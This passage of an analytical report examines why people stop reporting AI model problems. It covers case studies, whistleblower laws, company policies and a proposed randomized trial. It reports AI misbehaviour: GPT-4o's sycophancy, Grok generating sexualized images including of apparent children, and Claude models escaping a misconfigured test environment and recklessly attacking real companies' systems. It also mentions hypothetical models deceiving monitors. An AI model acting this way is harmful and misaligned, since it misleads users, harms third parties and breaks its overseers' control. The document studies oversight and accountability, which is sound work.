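There is no record of a threat against Jones before he published the letter, only of a closed case and an unanswered form. If anything was discouraging him then, it was futility. The lawyers' demand added a reason for fear, and he wrote that employees like him "should not be intimidated into staying silent". Neither futility nor fear stopped him, but the lack of a useful answer changed where he took his reports. The decision model gives people only one place to report. People who can also go to a regulator or a journalist may do so when the internal channel seems hopeless, so a company could lose internal reports and find the same complaints in the newspapers.

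Many of Jones's colleagues could read on the internal channel that he kept reporting problems and saw no action. If Goglia is right that employees learn from how a company treats other people's reports, his post could have discouraged many of them from reporting too. Nobody has published evidence of what the post's readers did afterwards.

### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the automated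 tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. On May 2, it published a longer account that called the release "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been hinting at something important. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to block future releases if the model behaved badly, even when its metrics looked good.

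The testers got better closure than most people who report problems. OpenAI explained why it had overruled them and admitted that it should have paid closer attention. But the explanation came after the harm, and OpenAI did not describe what it had told the testers at the time. It had apparently read and considered their doubts before rejecting them, so this was inaction rather than neglect.

The account contains no sign that testers were afraid to speak up, and fear would be surprising in people whose job was to give an opinion. A sense of futility is a more plausible reason for testers to stay silent. A tester who has seen good numbers outweigh a bad impression might stop mentioning impressions, and here the only warning from the hands-on testing was an impression. OpenAI's promise was meant to prevent that silence, but the company has not shown whether testers became more or less willing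 to raise vague doubts.

The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company had in effect acted on a vast number of small reports without asking what each user meant, which probably made the model worse.

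### Two rounds of complaints about Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had gotten worse. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but the cause was three separate bugs. The first started on August 5 and affected a small percentage of requests to one model. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

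Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) preserves the dated notices that the company posted on its status page after opening an incident in early September. Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had fixed two bugs, on September 12 that it had found the causes and was monitoring the repairs, and on September 17 that it had resolved the incident. The notices are close to the honest closures described above, and one thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the bugs. But the first notice to describe a bug came 35 days after that bug began.

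Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic eventually traced them to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to give faster answers | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

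The changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in internal use or tests. Two unrelated experiments had partly hidden the bug from its engineers. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, 50 days after the first change.

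Anthropic had explained that first change from the beginning. A message in the product told users why the default was now lower, and later notices reminded them that they could change it. This was in practice an "accepted, for this reason" response, but users kept complaining until Anthropic gave in, so a refusal that comes with reasons can leave people willing to argue.

Anthropic handled the bug less well. It fixed the bug on April 10 but did not publish an explanation until 13 days later, and in the meantime the third change made answers worse again. A user who noticed an improvement on April 11 and a decline on April 17 could not have known that they had different causes, and might reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had fixed nothing.

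Some users told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they had canceled their subscriptions. Others felt "gaslit", and one appreciated the explanation but did not trust that the problems were over. LeadDev argued that developers need information during an incident, not a detailed account weeks later. Anthropic said that users who sent reports through its feedback command or posted reproducible examples had made the repairs possible, and it reset everyone's usage limits.

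Customers have no job to lose, so fear of punishment is hardly a factor here. But canceled subscriptions are poor evidence of reporting fatigue, because customers may leave when the tool works badly even if the company answers complaints well. A drop in feedback messages per active user during the seven weeks before the explanation would be better evidence, but Anthropic did not publish those numbers.

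### Warnings about abusive images at xAI

In September 2025, twelve current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told Business Insider that they had regularly encountered sexually explicit material in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*. Some said that Grok, the company's chatbot, had produced such material. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025), annotators could flag illegal content in an internal system so that the company could quarantine it, and later also had to tell a manager.

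Flagging illegal material keeps it out of the training data but does not by itself stop the model from producing more. The press accounts don't mention any reply to the annotators. One former worker quit because of the amount of upsetting material, which suggests distress rather than reporting fatigue.

xAI sent no reports for 2024 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that collects them. The center received 67,000 reports involving generative AI that year. The zero may mean that the annotators' flags went no further, but the workers may have been describing events in 2025.

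Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X, the social network that offers Grok, repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let people make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI, whose own AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Users raised the alarm too, and in June 2025 a post about Grok editing photographs of real women to undress them received more than 27 million views.

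In December, xAI built its image editing into X for everyone with an account. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In January 2026, roughly seven months after the June post, X limited the feature to paying users and then announced it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing where such edits are illegal. xAI also began hiring more safety staff. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it would refuse illegal requests. A survivor of child abuse has since alleged in court that Grok used real images of her abuse to make new ones, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

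The safety teams repeatedly warned management, so fear did not keep them from reporting. Some of the people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared professional retribution for talking to the press. Layoffs were another reason to be afraid. xAI laid off 500 workers in September 2025, many of them annotators, and ABC 17 News cites a report that X cut half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety. At the regional airline that Whittingham described, reports fell tenfold after staff faced the prospect of redundancies.

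Futility is at least as likely. xAI had chosen to allow sexual content, so some of these warnings criticized a commercial decision, as British pilots' complaints about rosters did. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving, but Siddiqui and colleagues do not give their reasons. Whatever the reasons, the company lost people who would probably have reported the next problem.

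### Claude in other people's computers

Anthropic's most complete public follow-up concerned behavior that nobody had reported. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security test records. It found three cases in which Claude had done something similar, notified its testing partner and contacted or tried to contact the victims on July 27, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

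In each test, the model was given a simulated target to attack and told that it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since the models had apparently believed everything around them was simulated.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The company had also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

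In its September account, Anthropic reported that it had reproduced the behavior in a simulated version of one test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The company could not find a single root cause. It had added new tests and monitors, and had agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to staff and confidential records.

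A correction like this could encourage reporting more than a tidy explanation would, because an employee who had doubted the July account would have seen that the company was willing to change its mind in public. That is a guess, since nobody has measured whether reporting increased afterwards. The account is also Anthropic's own, and in July the company withheld most of the transcripts to protect the victims.

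The company plans to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what to include. In Benn and colleagues' terms, this is general information (mode C), like a hospital newsletter or NASA's *CALLBACK*. A tester who reports a strange answer would still need an individual reply.

### The people who reported once

These cases are known because somebody persisted, the press took an interest, or a company chose to publish. Like the evidence from Stafford Hospital, they leave out people who gave up early, such as an employee who emailed the Office of Responsible AI, heard nothing and never wrote again.

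Collections of cases have the same bias. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* covers 22 whistleblowing cases, selected from more than 70 and all drawn from public sources. All six people it names tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something in every case. This is weak evidence that persisting works, because people who gave up after the internal attempt could not have qualified. The other 16 cases reached the public through anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI considers the internal channels in those cases missing, inadequate or part of the problem, which suggests that internal reporting was futile, while the choice of anonymity suggests that the sources were afraid. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side.

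Known cases therefore cannot show how many people stayed silent, or whether more of them did so out of fear or because they thought reporting was futile. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many model-behavior reports staff, testers and annotators file, how many get an answer, and how long it takes. None of the company accounts described here includes those figures, although some laws and company policies now promise a reply. Anthropic's large numbers count the test records it searched, not the reports it received. Microsoft might have struggled to count reports even for its own use in early 2024, when its email address for AI concerns gave no tracking number to people who reported them.

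## Laws and company policies that promise a reply, and how to measure their effect

The laws that guarantee staff a reply mostly concern lawbreaking or catastrophe, and most model-behavior reports concern neither. For example, if a researcher who assesses catastrophic risks at a large AI company in California reports that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company must by law send the researcher monthly updates on its investigation. The company has no such duty if the same researcher reports that the model has started giving odd answers.

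### What the laws promise

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, large developers must let some employees report dangers anonymously. The company then has to send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and on any action it has taken. It must also show the reports and its responses to its directors and officers every quarter, apart from anyone a report accuses. The conditions are narrow:

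- The company must have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model above a very high computing threshold.
- The employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the act.

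A catastrophe here means a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control. The act sets no deadline for acknowledging a report and does not expressly require the company to give a reason when it stops investigating. Its fines of up to $1 million do not cover missed updates, so an employee who receives no updates would presumably have to sue. Illinois's SB 315 also requires monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

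The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (the Whistleblower Directive) comes closer to requiring that reporters learn what happened to their reports. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The Directive defines feedback as information about the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the grounds for it, so a reference number is not enough. However, only public authorities have to tell the reporter the final outcome, so a company could probably comply by explaining why it is still investigating.

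Three months is also long enough for the nurse in the decision model to give up.

Regulation 376/2014, the European Union's law on reporting aviation incidents, covers far more reports but promises the individual reporter less:

| | California SB 53 | Whistleblower Directive | Aviation regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act | Suspected breaches of certain EU laws | Anything they see as a hazard to aviation safety |
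| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Seven days | Not required |
| Later news | Monthly, to the reporter | Within three months, to the reporter | Regular, to all staff, about cases that led to action |
| Reasons | Not expressly required | Required | Not required |

Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 normally gives aviation companies 30 days to send the authorities a preliminary analysis of a risk and three months to send the final one. Companies don't have to send these analyses to the pilot who filed the report, and if they decide to take no action, they don't have to tell the pilot anything. Companies may often take no action. At an industry workshop for the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), fewer than half the participants had taken preventive or corrective action as a result of their analyses.

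The Commission concluded that a lack of feedback from the authorities reduced the motivation to report to some extent, as did the work of filling in mandatory fields. This conclusion relied heavily on surveys, consultations and workshops, so it mainly reflects the industry's opinion. The number of reports in the EU's central database rose, but the regulation also required every aviation organization to set up a voluntary reporting system, so the total cannot show whether individual pilots became more or less willing to report.

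### The AI Act, and behavior that breaks no rule

The Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office began enforcing much of the act the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An employee could now report, for example, that a company had not properly secured a powerful model against hackers, and the company would have to reply.

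Staff can also report directly to the AI Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a secure inbox where they can follow their report and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the office's tool also accepts reports of "harmful practices", so a reporter may not need to identify a broken rule.

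Users and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through separate routes, but they must give their names and allege an infringement. A company that complains about its supplier's model must also accept that the supplier can get access to the file. A small company that depends on one supplier might therefore be too afraid to complain, as a first officer on a temporary contract might be.

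Suppose an employee whose job is to assess catastrophic risks reports to a large AI company through its internal channel. What the company owes in return depends on the report:

| What the employee reports | Under SB 53 | Under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The model can help make a nerve agent, and the company plans to release it without safeguards | Monthly updates | A reply within three months, as a likely breach of the AI Act |
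| The company skipped a safety test that its published safety framework requires | Monthly updates | A reply only if this may also breach EU law |
| A model in training writes notes to a reviewer who does not exist | Nothing | Nothing |
| A chatbot agrees with users more than it did last month | Nothing | Nothing |

Under SB 53, catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's control, so a researcher who found a model deceiving its monitors could be owed updates on their report if the danger seemed great enough. But early signs of a problem are usually minor or ambiguous. The testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, for example, could not have named a law that OpenAI was breaking.

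A company's failure to respond can also become reportable, even when the model behavior an employee first reported was not. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored repeated reports of dangerous behavior might be in breach. The employee would then have a right to an answer about the company's inaction, though not about the behavior itself.

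Both laws require the reporter to make a legal judgment, which an engineer with a puzzling transcript may be unable to do. The aviation regulation avoids this for voluntary reports, because the reporter only has to perceive a hazard. Officials can still disagree about what belongs in the system. The European Ombudsman describes a report, partly about maintenance work on an aircraft in a tent, that the EU's aviation safety agency decided was not occurrence reporting. The agency looked into some of it under a separate confidential procedure.

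An AI version of the aviation rule would need its own definition of a hazard. The regulation's definition covers death, injury, damage and loss of function, so it would leave out a chatbot that flatters people or an image generator that makes fake nude images of them.

### What AI companies promise

A company is free to promise a reply to any report, whether or not the law requires one. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, compared the whistleblowing policies of nine AI companies. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' own answers to a survey. These are some of the scores for the five highest-ranked policies:

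| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned forms of retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right to appeal the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

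DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral scored 0 on all six, except that Alibaba got 2 for its ban on retaliation and Mistral got 2 for anonymous contact.

The four leading companies have done more to address employees' fear of retaliation than their sense that reporting is futile. They averaged between 6 and 8 on protection from retaliation, but between 2 and 6 on how they investigate reports and communicate with reporters. An employee at one of these companies may be fairly safe from punishment but have no promise of learning what happened to their report.

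None of the 29 criteria covers the reasons companies give for closing reports, so the index cannot show which companies explain their refusals. Only one company answered the institute's survey question about deadlines. It chose the option to acknowledge reports within seven days and give updates within 30, but not the stricter options, which also promised a final outcome within 90 days.

A zero can mean that the institute found no information. Meta keeps its full policy private, and Anthropic has an internal whistleblowing policy besides its published one, so both companies may promise more than their scores suggest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. It also notes the institute's long record of campaigning, which matters less for a question as simple as whether a policy contains a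 seven-day deadline.

SB 53 entitles covered employees to report anonymously and to get monthly updates, but a company cannot update someone it has no way to reach. Anthropic was the only company with a full score for a channel that lets it reply to anonymous reporters. If the others have no such channel, their staff would have to choose between getting a reply and staying anonymous, which protects them from punishment.

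Company policies sometimes cover more than the laws do. All three companies that answered a question about scope included credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken. Reports of odd model behavior could qualify, although an engineer might hesitate to report a chatbot's tone through a whistleblowing channel. Most such reports probably go to a bug tracker or a team chat, where these policies may not apply.

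The index also tends to equate trust with freedom from fear. Its example of good practice is a staff survey in which at least 70% agree they can raise safety concerns without fear. The NHS would narrowly pass this test, although its staff were much less confident that their organization would act on their concerns. A company that asked only about fear would not learn whether its staff expected it to act.

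### What insiders have said so far

In 2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* summarized interviews with current and former employees. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would be ineffective, and others suspected it would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gave no numbers, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually dissatisfied.

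AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, on what keeps people from speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. In June 2026 AIWI was still inviting answers and had promised a report, but had posted no results on its survey page.

The answers will be hard to generalize because employees choose whether to take part. The survey could still show whether the same people complain of both fear and futility, which the published hospital percentages usually do not. To study reporting fatigue, AIWI would also need to ask whether respondents had reported before, what reply they got, and whether they had reported again.

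### What a company could measure

In 2025, AIWI asked AI companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how satisfied reporters are, and how much employees trust the system. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as unusually open about their whistleblowing systems, including through annual statistics. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish a yearly summary of employee reports. The summary will cover reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so it will reveal little about how companies respond to internal reports.

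Three numbers would tell a company most of what it needs to know about its replies.

Time to first reply should run from submission until a person who has read the report responds, not until the system sends an automatic receipt. The company also has to count reports that got no answer. If it receives 100 reports in a month, answers 40 of them after an average of three days, and never answers the other 60, its average reply time is still three days. A better measure is the share of all reports answered within 30 days, which here is at most 40%.

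The company should measure how many of all the reports filed in a given quarter were closed with a reason, because a share of closed reports alone would leave out those still open. Someone outside the responsible team should also reread a random sample of the reasons. Otherwise, replies that only send the reporter elsewhere, like Microsoft's first reply to Shane Jones, would count as reasons.

The **share of reporters who report again** comes closest of the three measures to capturing reporting fatigue. The company could take everyone who filed a first report between January and June and count how many filed another within six months of the deadline for a reply. Anonymous reporters need a private case number, or the company cannot tell a returning reporter from a new one. The share can fall for good reasons, since someone whose only complaint led to a repair may have nothing more to report.

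An AI company can sometimes tell those explanations apart better than a hospital can, because much of what a model does leaves a record. OpenAI told the institute that software reviews its staff's sessions with coding agents and flags actions that may not match the user's intentions. A company with such a monitor could have a reviewer confirm which sessions were faulty, then check what share of them employees had also reported. If that share fell while the number of faulty sessions stayed the same, people would be reporting less of what they saw.

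Employees who know about the monitor may leave the reporting to it, and some may become afraid to report when software is reading their work.

The company should also ask staff separately whether they fear the consequences of reporting and whether they expect it to change anything. A rising share of anonymous reports would suggest fear, while people who report once under their own names and never again would more likely think reporting is futile.

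### A trial that randomizes teams

People who are already keen to report may get more replies, so these measures cannot show that replies lead people to report again. A company could test this by giving better replies to randomly chosen reporters.

A company testing the effect of replies should choose whole teams, rather than individuals, to receive them. Colleagues show each other interesting replies, so an engineer who got none would still learn that the company responds. The difference between the groups would then shrink even if replies worked well. Separate teams can still influence each other, so the company should put teams that share an office or a project in the same group.

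The trial could work like this:

1. List everyone who filed a model-behavior report in the previous year, and fix the list before choosing any teams.
2. Assign half the teams at random to the new replies. Their reporters get an account of what happened to last year's reports, then an answer from a person within a week of each new one, and a reason at closure.
3. Leave the other teams with the usual system, including every reply that the law requires.
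4. Have engineers who do not know which team a report came from decide what to fix, so that both groups get the same repairs.
5. After six months, compare the share of listed people in each group who have reported again.

The list of last year's reporters has to be made before any replies go out, because replies might change who reports. Replies might encourage hesitant colleagues to file a first report. If those people seldom filed a second, the repeat rate could fall in the teams that got replies even though the replies had helped. Starting with last year's reporters would also show whether a late explanation can bring back people who have given up reporting, as the replies in Kampala did for some residents.

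If repairs were equal across groups, the trial could show whether a message encourages reporting independently of any repair, which no earlier trial has settled. The company could run this test without leaving a hazard in place.

The number of reporters it needs depends on how large an effect it hopes to detect. Suppose 30% of reporters would normally report again and replies raise this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs

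n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 people

The number 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The ten-point rise is plausible but not certain. In Kampala, replies raised the share of earlier recruits who reported by about nine points, and on FixMyStreet a repair was associated with a rise of about seven points.

The calculation treats every reporter as independent, but members of one team share a manager and a workload and tend to behave alike. The usual correction multiplies the result by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of reporters per team and ρ is the share of the variation in repeat reporting that comes from differences between teams. With ten reporters in each team:

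| ρ | Reporters per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 417 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 512 | 52 |
| 0.10 | 671 | 68 |

At a ρ of 0.05, the company needs 1,024 reporters in all. If one employee in five files a report each year, it needs about 5,000 employees. A smaller company could detect a rise from 30% to 50% with about 130 reporters per group, but replies had a much smaller effect in Kampala. Several companies could instead run the same trial and pool the results.

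A company that wants every team to get the new replies eventually can introduce them in stages and choose the order by lottery. Teams still waiting then serve as the comparison group.

### More replies and more trivial reports

Replies could also bring in reports that nobody needs. In the decision model, someone who has come to expect a response with probability 0.29 reports a problem only if a response would be worth about 3.5 times the effort of reporting. If good replies raise that estimate to 0.8, a response worth 1.25 times the effort is enough. The additional reports will therefore be about problems for which a response is worth less. Some will describe the near misses and faint warnings that the company most wants to hear about, and others will describe typing errors and matters of taste.

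A person may also come to value the reply itself, whatever the problem, and replies in Kampala did bring in more unusable messages.

Suppose a company receives 100 reports a month, 30 of them useful, before it introduces the new replies, and 200 a month, 45 of them useful, afterwards. The share of useful reports has fallen from 30% to 22.5%, but the company learns about 15 more real problems. If each report takes half an hour to read and answer, the extra 100 reports take 50 hours, or a little over three hours for each additional useful report. That time would be well spent if one of the additional useful reports concerned a model that deceives its monitors, but hard to justify if they were all about formatting.

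The staff also need to find those 50 hours, or replies will slow down and reporters will drop out again.

Under the Whistleblower Directive, member states may let a public authority close a report that is clearly minor or only repeats an earlier one, as long as the authority tells the reporter and gives its reasons. Authorities may also deal with serious reports first when too many arrive, although the deadlines stay the same. An AI company could likewise close a repeated report with a one-line answer, such as "we have 12 reports of this already and expect to fix it in the next version." It should still count the repeats, because they help engineers judge whether an odd answer is a rare error or a recurring one.

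In the trial, reviewers who do not know which teams got the new replies could grade each report as useful or not. The company should then compare the number of useful reports per listed person and the hours spent reading and answering reports, because a higher repeat rate alone could come entirely from trivial reports.
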